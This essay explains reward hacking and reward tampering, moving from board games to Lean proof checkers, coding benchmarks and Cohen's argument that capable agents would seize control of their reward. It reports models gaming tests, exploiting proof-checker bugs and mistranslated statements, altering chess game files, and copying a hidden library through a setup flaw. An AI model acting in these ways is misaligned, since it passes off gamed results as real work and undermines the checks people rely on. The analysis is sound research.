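CoastRunners had a win condition, as chess does, and the agent could affect nothing outside the game, but the researchers rewarded something other than winning. If DeepMind had rewarded AlphaZero for capturing pieces, the program could have earned more reward by prolonging won games until it had captured everything it could. Pan and colleagues cite a similar case from 2017 in Pong, the table-tennis video game, where an agent trained on a learned reward came to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.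 A closed domain alone doesn't prevent reward hacking, so the sceptics' explanation of AlphaZero's record needs to be more precise.

Designers have a practical reason to reward points instead of finishing the race. A boat finishes at most once per attempt, and one that steers at random may never finish, so a learner rewarded only for finishing gets almost nothing to learn from. It can score points much more often. Even random games of Go end with a winner, so designers can use the exact reward from the start of training, which many other tasks do not allow.

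### More capable agents and worse results

Pan and colleagues tested how such failures depend on the agent's power. They used four simulated settings: road traffic with a few self-driving cars; pandemic restrictions in a population modelled on Austin, Texas; insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes; and the Atari flying game Riverraid. For each setting they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true reward, while making the neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the setting.

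| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
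| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some network size. True reward fell in one of the four cases where the proxy listed the right aims with the wrong weights, and in four of the five where the proxy left an aim out, replaced it or measured it in only one place. Nine cases are too few to support a general rule.

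In the third traffic case, a self-driving car had to join a motorway from a ramp. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a threshold in network size, agents stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars travel at 30 metres a second and that a merging car slows everyone to 28. The average speed is then 28 if the car merges and 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, if it stays parked. Parking gives the higher average speed, even though the car's passengers never reach their destination.

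Pan and colleagues checked whether their proxies were simply poor measures of the true reward. Over 30 runs for each network they tested, most proxies correlated positively with the true reward, including some that agents hacked. A designer who examined the behaviour of an ordinary agent would have found the proxy sensible, just as step counts are a sensible measure of health for people who don't fake their steps. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, which fits the idea that optimisation moves an agent away from the behaviour for which the proxy was accurate.

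Finer control of the cars also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, larger networks trained on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did. Some Riverraid agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classes such bugs as faults in the environment rather than the reward, though it calls the boundary between the two fuzzy.

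Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be flawed, so the rate of five in nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. They also chose the "true" rewards, and one choice is debatable. In the insulin experiment, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers counted this as a failure because it cost the patient more overall, with insulin priced at 32 cents a unit and an emergency visit at 1,350 dollars, but a doctor might well prefer the larger networks' treatment.

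### What newer experiments have changed

Later work on language models challenges the idea that stronger agents hack more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of several sizes and found that larger ones hacked less, though the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still hacked at a rate of 11.9% under the better reward design. *Countdown-Code* (2026) suggests that size alone is a poor predictor of hacking. The study showed some models examples of hacking, then trained models on a proxy reward while recording the true reward separately. After seeing the examples, most models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to exploit the proxy, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hardly ever did. In other models the hacking came with a loss of real ability, and some abandoned correct solutions they had already learned to produce.

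The most detailed evidence comes from programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an entire operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would require both in a single query. The paper measured reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

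Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Agents built on stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, though none of the gaps reached zero. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents revise their programs for more rounds, the gaps did not reliably shrink, and the worst ones often grew.

The two sets of results probably differ because the tasks differ. In Pan's traffic example, the behaviour with the highest proxy reward was itself wrong, so better optimisation led straight to it. A correct program, on the other hand, passes every visible test, so a programmer good enough to write one gains nothing by cheating. An agent resorts to tricks when honest work earns too little reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this reading with a direct test. It limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step,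 and the lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking. When it made the problems easier instead, one of two models never returned to hacking. In the fitness example, this corresponds to changing the reward for a unit of exercise while k stays fixed.

Pan and colleagues also worried that sudden drops come with little warning. They tested several detectors that compared a new agent's behaviour with that of a trusted one, and each did barely better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. *SimHack*, published in October 2026, describes a method that simulates training to predict when hacking will begin. It reports that the predictions held up when the model's size, the learning rate and other settings changed, but presents the method as a tool for comparing the risk of different training plans rather than an exact forecast. According to *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic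 Exploitation* (2026), models first get better at judging whether their own answers are correct, then at predicting whether the scorer will accept them, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before hacking becomes frequent. If that order is general, developers could watch for the earlier steps.

True reward can also recover. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a simple form of optimisation, generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. True reward often fell as the number of answers grew, and in some runs it collapsed from the start. In others it fell or stayed flat, then rose sharply once the number was large. True reward therefore does not always decline steadily or follow the threshold pattern in Pan's experiments.

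### Tasks with checkable results

Defenders of experience-driven learning can reply that Go is less special than it looks, since a program can check the results of many useful open-world tasks. For some of these tasks, the program can check everything that matters about the answer. If someone asks for the prime factors of a large number, a computer can multiply the proposed factors together and test each for primality. A program can also check whether a route on a fixed map is the shortest, and a formal verifier can check a proof of a stated theorem. For tasks like these, AlphaZero's reward is a fair precedent.

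Most of the signals that Silver and Sutton list only stand in for the goal. They include profit, sales, exam results, energy consumption and the strength of a material in a simulator. A program can read each number, but each measures only part of what people want. A manufacturer who asks for a stronger material also wants it to be affordable and safe to handle. A language student wants to be able to hold a conversation, and an exam score leaves out much of that ability. Byrnes adds that an agent rewarded for the score might bribe or threaten whoever administers the exam. A check would then confirm the score without showing how the student got it.

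Software lies between the two groups, and it matters most in practice because tests are easy to run and agents now write code in bulk. The visible tests in *SpecBench* were correct but did not check how features worked together, which the specification required. This omission grows with the size of the program, since ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests, and found that its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Some small programs had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some large ones divided easily into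 separate parts.

The gap can result from dishonest work or from honest work that fell short. One agent plainly hacked the tests by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. An agent that tried to make its features work together and failed would show the same kind of gap. Either way, the person relying on the tests has the same practical problem, because the reward indicates success when the program doesn't work.

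Better tests can shrink the gap, since the hidden tests caught much of what the visible ones missed. But someone has to think of the missing requirement first, and writing tests for a large system may take as much work as reviewing it. Some requirements can't be tested, such as whether other programmers can understand the code. Others concern what the agent does along the way, such as whether it deleted someone's files to free up space. If only the checkable requirements earn reward, an agent with limited effort has a reason to put less of it into the rest.

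People usually leave such requirements unstated because another person would take them for granted. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that language models handle unstated requirements fairly well because they learned from human text. An agent that gets its aims from reinforcement learning, he argues, will instead be shaped by the literal code of its reward function, whatever the programmers meant. Zhao and colleagues' results fit the first half of this claim, since they found that stronger models were better at inferring what a specification was meant to achieve. Two of the three remedies that OpenAI proposed for the boat race in 2016 also relied on people. One was to use human demonstrations, because most people would try to finish the course, and the other was to use human feedback on the agent's attempts. Ineffable Intelligence's planned superlearner would start without common sense learned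 from people, so its designers would have to put far more of what they want into the reward.

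## Proof checkers as a source of reward

Designers can avoid most of the work of writing a reward for mathematical proofs, because logicians have already set down the rules of valid reasoning and a program can apply them. The proof checker Lean supplied AlphaProof's reward, as the rules of chess supplied AlphaZero's. AlphaProof is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether a reward can stay exact outside board games.

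### How AlphaProof turned proving into a game

A proof in Lean is a piece of code. The user states a theorem and enters a series of commands, called tactics, each of which replaces the current goal with simpler ones. Induction, for example, turns a claim about all whole numbers into two goals, the case of zero and the step from n to n + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Lemmata's blog post *alphaproof and the imo* explains that AlphaProof treated this as a game in which each tactic was a move and the program won if Lean accepted the finished proof. A tree search like AlphaZero's looked several tactics ahead.

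Unlike a chess program, which can make its own practice games, a prover needs a supply of problems. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the final training collection at 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them over several weeks, and each verified proof became training material for its network, which could then solve harder problems. Disproofs were useful because automatic translation can easily produce false statements, and a program that could only prove things would waste its effort on them.

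Boulay, Moulin and Chai, in *Alphaproof and the IMO*, a set of student slides, show a reward of −1 in the proof tree, which makes short proofs worth more than long ones. Some tactics leave several goals, all of which need a proof, and in that case the search passes back the reward of the hardest one, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers. Suppose a tactic costs 1 and leaves two goals, one of them three steps from completion and the other seven. The value of the position before the tactic is then

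−1 + min(−3, −7) = −8

When the ordinary search failed on a hard problem, AlphaProof trained on that problem alone. It generated variations of the target theorem, tried to prove or disprove them, and updated its network with each success until it could prove the original. Lemmata compares this to a person who is stuck and tries a slightly different problem for ideas. The network kept learning while in use, and Lean's proof checks remained its only source of reward.

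For the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, the separate geometry program, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. One solution took minutes and others took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

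Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. One asks how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid of hidden monsters, and Lemmata reports that the team apparently took more than a day to express it in Lean. A formal verifier can reward answers only to questions that somebody has stated formally.

### What the kernel certifies

Tactics are complicated programs and may contain errors. Lean protects its users from most of these errors with a small program called the kernel, which checks each step of the fully detailed proofs that tactics build against the rules of logic. If a faulty tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it, so users need to trust only the kernel, not the thousands of tactics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that acceptance by a small trusted kernel gives "a much stronger guarantee of correctness". *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*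 makes the bolder claim that Lean's verdict on AlphaProof's output is as reliable as the axioms of mathematics.

The guarantee has a precise content. If the kernel accepts a proof of a formal statement S, and the kernel itself has no bugs, then

A ⊢ S

which means that S follows from the axioms A. A mathematician usually starts from a question Q in ordinary language, and Q does not appear in this formula. The kernel cannot tell whether S expresses Q. It also takes as given any axioms that the author of the file has added to A. And a user normally sees the kernel's verdict through other software, which may have bugs of its own. Provers have found ways to profit from these weaknesses.

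### A mistranslated problem

Consider a school exercise: the fourth root of 16, raised to the power x, equals 8; show that x = 3. The fourth root of 16 is 2, and 2³ = 8, so the claim is true. A translator might write it in Lean as

theorem root_power (x : ℝ) (h : ((16 : ℝ)^(1/4))^x = 8) : x = 3

Here x is a real number, h is the assumption and x = 3 is the conclusion. The line looks right, but by default Lean treats the 1/4 in this position as whole-number division, which discards the remainder, so 1/4 is 0. Then 16⁰ is 1, and 1 raised to any power x is 1, so the assumption becomes 1 = 8.

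Any statement follows from a contradictory assumption. A prover can simplify h, reach the contradiction and finish in a step or two without working out x. It could prove x = 100 just as easily. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuously true. The proof is valid and the kernel should accept it, but it has nothing to do with the exercise. A search that is penalized for every step will tend to find this kind of proof early because it is so short.

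Problems that ask for an answer allow another trick. Problem 2 of the 2024 Olympiad asks for all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which a certain sequence of greatest common divisors is eventually constant. The only such pair is (1, 1). If the prover may choose the solution set itself and then has to prove it correct, it can choose "the set of all pairs that satisfy the condition" and prove this in one line. No examiner would accept this answer, but the formal statement doesn't rule it out. The AlphaProof team fixed the candidate answers before the proving began. *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), an online thread opened by Eric Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, includes a reader's quotation from the Nature paper on this point. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidates for each such problem, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof then tried to prove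 or disprove the candidates.

Mistranslations did little harm in training. As Lemmata observes, the team only needed many statements in Lean, whether or not they matched the original problems. A prover that learns to spot contradictory assumptions has also learned a legitimate technique, since proof by contradiction works the same way. In the contest, a mistranslated problem would have made the result worthless, so people translated the six problems themselves, which would hardly have been possible for the 80 million used in training.

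### Provers that profited from errors

In April 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean prover trained partly by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 if it did not (Ren, Shao et al., 2025). In each round the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems. The larger of its two versions, with 671 billion parameters, proved 217 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection of formalised competition problems, and 49 of the 658 in PutnamBench, which comes from an American undergraduate contest.

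Within days, members of the Lean community were examining the proofs in their public chat. Thomas Zhu reported that one miniF2F test problem was formalised incorrectly, and that both DeepSeek and the team behind a rival system, Kimina Prover, had overlooked the error (Rute and Zhu, 2025). Kimina Prover had not solved the problem, but DeepSeek's prover had, and in Zhu's view it "very apparently exploited" the error. Jason Rute worried about statements that misused Lean's command for declaring axioms. A prover can prove anything from contradictory axioms, and he thought it possible that the model had "solved" a number of problems in this way, though he gave no count.

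Ren and colleagues had also noticed that a small version of the prover, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the large one had not, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62. The small model's proofs often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and a related lemma called Cardinal.natCast_inj, while the large model's proofs used neither. Ren and colleagues presented this as an unexpected skill, under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". Rute (2025) instead identified the Cardinal.toNat trick, combined with a tactic called "apply?", as a way to trigger a bug, and asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof behind its published scores.

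Rute expected the miniF2F score to lose only one solution, or about 0.4 percentage points. The combined PutnamBench total could fall by 21% if all 13 of the extra solutions were invalid, but at the time DeepSeek had not released those proofs for others to check.

Each model could write a proof directly or reason in words first. In the published results, reasoning first raised the small model's best score on miniF2F from 75% to 82%, and it also helped on three other problem collections. On PutnamBench, however, it cut the small model's total from 23 problems to 11, while raising the large model's from 16 to 49. A reversal like that doesn't prove that a model is exploiting a bug, but it is a good reason to look for one. If the checker used in training had the same bug, every proof that successfully exploited it earned the full reward of 1, the same as a valid proof.

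Bugs of this kind still occur. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in September 2026, shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a bogus short proof of that theorem as "checked". The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to that one, and the developers fixed it in the next release candidate. The demonstration was a joking reference to Anthropic's announcement of a complete Lean proof of the same theorem, 13 million lines long. It gives no reason to think Anthropic's proof is wrong. But nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so readers depend on the checking software for almost everything except the statement, which is short enough for any mathematician to inspect.

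These cases make AlphaProof's clean record slightly more informative than AlphaZero's, because a Lean prover has had real opportunities to hack its reward, which similar systems appear to have taken, while a chess program had almost none. But Google DeepMind's announcement does not report how many training proofs relied on a mistranslated statement, so AlphaProof's rate cannot be compared with DeepSeek's.

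### Scoring code with holes

Many mathematical searches use a verifier much less strict than Lean. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite computer programs, scores each new version with an evaluator that the user supplies, and builds on the versions that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, tested on 67 problems, matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several.

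They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. Some evaluators relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Others leaked because they checked a condition such as positivity only at a limited number of points. Suppose that a problem requires a function f to be at least 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

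f(x) = cos(20πx)

equals 1 at every one of these points and passes, although it falls to −1 halfway between each pair. Testing ten times as many points doesn't solve the problem, because cos(200πx) passes that test too.

A sound repair has to cover the gaps between test points. If the test points are a distance h apart, every x lies within h/2 of one. If f can also change by at most L for each unit of x, then requiring f ≥ Lh/2 at the test points guarantees that f is never negative. For cos(20πx), L is about 63 and h is 0.1, so the function would have to be at least 3.1 at each test point. It is only 1 there, so the test rejects it. The repaired test rejects every function that goes below zero, but it also rejects some that stay above zero, and it needs a proven value of L.

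Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical. Even without leaks, the system sometimes tended toward stable, trivial solutions, and they had to design an evaluator that steered it away from them. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, leaves it to the mathematician to write scoring code that reflects the intended mathematics and to supply the argument from finite tests to a theorem.

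Lean can do part of that last job. One of the 67 problems is to find how small a Kakeya set, which contains a line in every direction, can be in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a promising construction in three dimensions. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula for its size and a proof, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians could not compare Deep Think's formula with exact counts because it was only approximate, so they checked the proof by hand. They note that the Lean step worked only for fairly simple proofs whose ingredients were already in Lean's mathematical library.

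### Checking the statement as well as the proof

Provers have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős on its own, though these solutions had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. As the problems get harder and the proofs longer, users have more reason to check the statement and the software separately.

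*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* links to one tool for this, the Lean project's comparator. It takes a trusted copy of the statement and tests whether the submitted file proves it using only permitted axioms. A prover that changes the theorem or adds its own axiom will fail. The comparator would not catch the error in the fourth-root exercise if the trusted copy already contained it.

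*ProofGate* is an audit tool that also targets that case. It inspects the axioms that a proof depends on, searches for banned tactics, looks for signs that a problem is vacuous, and scores how well the formal statement matches the original. *ProofGate* reports an axiom audit of 635 published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a Kimina prover. The check for vacuous problems uses the negated statement, which helps in cases like the fourth-root exercise. With 1/4 equal to 0, a prover can establish both x = 3 and x ≠ 3, so the exercise's assumptions must be contradictory. The matching score is weaker, because it estimates agreement between a sentence and a formula, which no kernel can certify.

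Another approach is to have many people look at the statements. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Formal Conjectures, a shared library of open problems in Lean, with numbered versions and fixed subsets for testing. Researchers can correct an error once for everyone, and each result refers to a definite version of the problem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) put its formalisations through a fixed set of seven automatic checks. It formalised seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, which took 258 lemmas and theorems in total, without using "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It argues that the effort is worthwhile because AI helped to find both original proofs, and readers most need a machine check when no person worked out the argument.

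Even a perfect check of the statement leaves out things mathematicians care about, such as whether a result is new. *From Solvers to Research* discusses a project that screened 700 Erdős problems marked as open in an online database and reported 13 successes. Some of those were solutions the project had found in existing literature, so 13 in 700 is not a rate of new proofs.

### Formal verifiers for code, science and business

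A formal verifier gives a learner a reward almost as exact as the result of a game. The rules of Go define winning once for every game, whereas in mathematics the verifier's kernel stays the same but each new problem brings a new statement, and a person has to check that it expresses the intended problem. That works well when the statement is much shorter than its proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes one line to state and 13 million to prove.

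Under those conditions the user doesn't have to trust the prover. Even a system that cared only about reward, as Byrnes expects of such learners, would have to produce a valid proof to earn it, provided that the statement and the checker were sound. A valid proof is therefore little evidence of what the system was pursuing.

Like a proof, the factors of a large number are hard to find but easy for a program to check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects other problems of this kind. Finding better methods for multiplying matrices, as AlphaEvolve did, is another example.

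Programmers can also write formal specifications for software and have Lean check a proof that the code meets them. Unlike tests, a proof covers every possible input, but it doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Adding a clause that the output must contain exactly the items of the input makes the specification complete enough for most purposes. Two clauses are easy to read, but a specification for an online shop or an operating system could run to hundreds of pages, with as many chances for an omission as the tests in *SpecBench* had.

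In science, a verifier can confirm that a prediction follows from a set of equations, but only an experiment can show whether the equations describe nature. A reward based on experiments depends on instruments and on people's interpretation of the readings, so it has the same weaknesses as the fitness coach's step counter. A learner rewarded for proofs about a model of a chemical reaction would be in a closed domain, regardless of how the real reaction went.

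Formal verifiers help least with business tasks. A program can usefully check that accounts balance or that a delivery plan doesn't overload any lorry. But a company's most important goals have no formal definition, so someone would have to choose a formal condition to stand in for them. If a manager chose fewer complaints as the condition, an agent could meet it by removing the complaints form from the website, and even a flawless verifier would accept the result.

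## What the system can reach: the game board and the open computer

An agent can remove a complaints form only if it can edit the website. When AlphaZero played chess, it could only choose legal moves. The code that scored the game and the controls for stopping the training run were on the same company's computers as AlphaZero, but no chess move affected them.

AlphaZero therefore had two protections, an exact reward and a limited reach, which are easy to confuse because board games provide both. An agent with an exact reward but a broad reach may still go wrong by interfering with whatever produces the reward.

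### Paths from an action to the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates this kind of interference from other reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners collected its points under the game's own rules, so it exploited the reward function but left it intact. An agent tampers when it interferes with the process that produces the reward, either by changing the reward function itself or by corrupting the information that the function receives. A fitness coach that straps the step tracker to a paint shaker corrupts the information, because the code that counts steps still works correctly but receives false data.

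Their tool is the causal influence diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. For a move in Go, the diagram looks like this:

move → board position → reward ← scoring rules

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if its actions can affect that thing and that thing can affect its reward. A Go program's moves affect the board position, which affects its reward. The scoring rules also affect the reward, but the moves can't change them, so the program has no reason to try. This is true however strong the program becomes, because playing better doesn't change what its moves can affect.

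Now suppose an agent works on a computer's file system, and the program that scores its work is stored in one of the files it can change. The diagram has two paths:

action → the files it should work on → reward
action → the scoring program → reward

The lower path may give the agent a reason to alter the scoring program. Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can rule out such a reason but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. The agent may never discover the effect or may gain nothing from it.

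They illustrate the problem with a small grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Two settings, d and r, each either +1 or −1, determine what the objects are worth:

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are d = +1 and r = −1. At the start the settings are wrong and reward rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects them. If it walks over the square of a setting, that setting flips. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the agent's main options are these:

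| Plan | Reward the agent receives | Reward under the correct settings |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then bring in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring in both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Set both values to +1 and bring in everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives will choose the last plan. The formula stays the same and is always calculated correctly, but the agent controls two of the numbers in it.

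One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, even for times after that function has changed. If S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t is the settings at that time, an agent choosing at time k would maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). The agent then gains nothing by flipping a setting, because it still scores the plan with the old settings. But if the agent takes into account that its later choices will follow the later settings, it has a reason to protect its current ones. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its current settings would govern all its later actions doesn't avoid the user, and it collects diamonds as intended.

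These results need assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues concede that many settings will not fully meet them. The remedy also concerns agents that plan with an explicit reward function. Most language-model agents are instead trained with algorithms that strengthen whatever behaviour earned reward. Under such algorithms, one successful act of tampering makes the next more likely, whether or not the agent planned it.

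### The argument that advanced agents will take over their reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) goes further and argues that a sufficiently capable agent probably would tamper. Michael Cohen explains the paper's central thought experiment on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In it, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. This removes the problem of proxy rewards, since the number is exactly what the designers want to raise. But the agent still has to receive the number, so engineers point a camera at the box, and software reads the digits and passes them on as the reward.

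The agent now has two explanations of its reward. It may come from the number on the box or from the number the camera sees. The two numbers are the same throughout normal training, so every observation is equally probable under both explanations. The Bayes factor is 1, and no amount of ordinary experience can favour the box. The agent could test this by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward jumps to 1 while the box still shows 0.4, the camera explanation is right.

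An example with invented numbers shows why the agent would have reason to run such a test. Suppose the box stays at 0.4, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera explanation only a 1% chance. The agent loses at most one step's reward, or 0.4, by testing. If the camera explanation is true, it can collect 1 instead of 0.4 on each of the other 999 steps, a gain of about 599. At a 1% chance, the expected gain is about 6, which is 15 times the largest possible loss.

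The full argument rests on six premises, paraphrased here:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works, so it will think of the camera explanation.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding, so it will run a test that is worth running.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the box explanation.
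4. The test is cheap whichever explanation is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. Taking lasting control of the camera's input is such an achievement.
6. An advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent at any contest that it is possible to win. People trying to restore the camera would be the weaker opponent.

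Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* claims the six assumptions imply that an agent controlling its reward and planning over the long term would cause everyone to die. The reason is that the agent can always make its control a little more secure, and doing so uses resources that people need.

Critics have questioned whether agents trained with reward pursue reward at all. Training might instead use reward to give an agent a fixed aim, such as improving the world. Such an agent would see the card trick as a way of fooling its own camera and would have no use for it. Defenders reply that the premises apply even to an agent with no ultimate desire for reward, as long as it revises its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success. The thought experiment cannot settle this disagreement about how trained systems generalise,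 because it describes an agent that is assumed to learn its goal from reward.

The premise about bias is doubtful for a system trained on human data. People know that holding a match to a thermometer doesn't warm the house, and a language model has learned from a great deal of text written by such people. The argument better fits a learner without human data, such as Ineffable Intelligence's planned superlearner. The premise that an agent loses little by running a test is also questionable, because developers who catch an agent covering its camera can change the agent, so it may lose much more than one step's reward.

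Cohen and colleagues discuss several designs that might avoid the problem, including myopia (where the agent plans only for its next reward), imitation of people, and risk aversion, but they raise concerns about each. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on the camera. They note that most published reward hacking was benign and that designers could usually fix it by changing the objective, but they argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective in a complex environment will tend to produce a catastrophe.

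AlphaZero does not meet two of the argument's conditions. It had a limited range of actions, while the argument assumes a rich one, and its environment was known, because the designers gave its search the code for the effects of every move. Cohen says in the interview that AlphaGo may be better described as "optimal control" than as reinforcement learning for this second reason. In his view, nobody can supply such code for the real world, so an agent there has to work out for itself where its reward comes from. AlphaZero's clean record is therefore consistent with the argument, but gives no reason to expect the same from agents that do meet its conditions.

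### Other ways to win a board game

The evolved program that won five-in-a-row by crashing its opponent could reach more than AlphaZero but less than Cohen's agent. It played distant moves, and the opposing program ran out of memory representing so large a board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes the case.

The program could only name a square, just as AlphaZero could only name a move. Its reach was longer because naming a distant square affected the opponent's memory in a way the organisers had not considered. A chess board has 64 squares, and AlphaZero's fixed list contains no move outside them. A system's reach therefore depends both on which actions are permitted and on what the surrounding software does with each one, which is much easier to check when the list is short.

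A variant of the program crashed an opponent by chance, and the algorithm kept that variant because it scored well. By Everitt and colleagues' definition this was not tampering, because the scoring rule correctly awarded the game to the side that was still running.

Language models have since faced a similar choice with far more ways to act. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told models to win a game against a strong chess engine and let them type commands on the computer where the game ran. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often altered the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. Older language models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

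AlphaZero and these language models had the same goal, to win at chess. When AlphaZero's position was lost, it could still only make chess moves, so it lost. A language model in a lost position could change the record of where the pieces stood. That record determined the result, so changing it meant tampering with the input to the score.

The experiment is limited as evidence about aims. The models were told to win, and a model might reasonably have taken the commands to be part of the puzzle. They were also language models that had not learned chess through self-play, so it is unclear how far the results generalise to systems that had. Still, the comparison is unusually close, because the game and the goal are the same and the biggest difference is what the player can act on.

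### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent needs to run commands and change files, so its designers cannot give it a list of 4,672 safe actions. Its reward usually comes from tests that run on a computer, sometimes the same one. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that a reasoning model had learned during training to tamper with coding tests so that they passed without working code. The wrong answers that *SpecBench* measured in other agents went through unaltered tests.

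OpenAI found more elaborate cases when it reviewed the training of a research model whose agents later broke into another company's systems. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could check its work by sending inputs to the hidden library and comparing the outputs with its own. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agent used a flaw in this setup to reach the original program and copied it into its answer. The copy matched perfectly and earned a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks.

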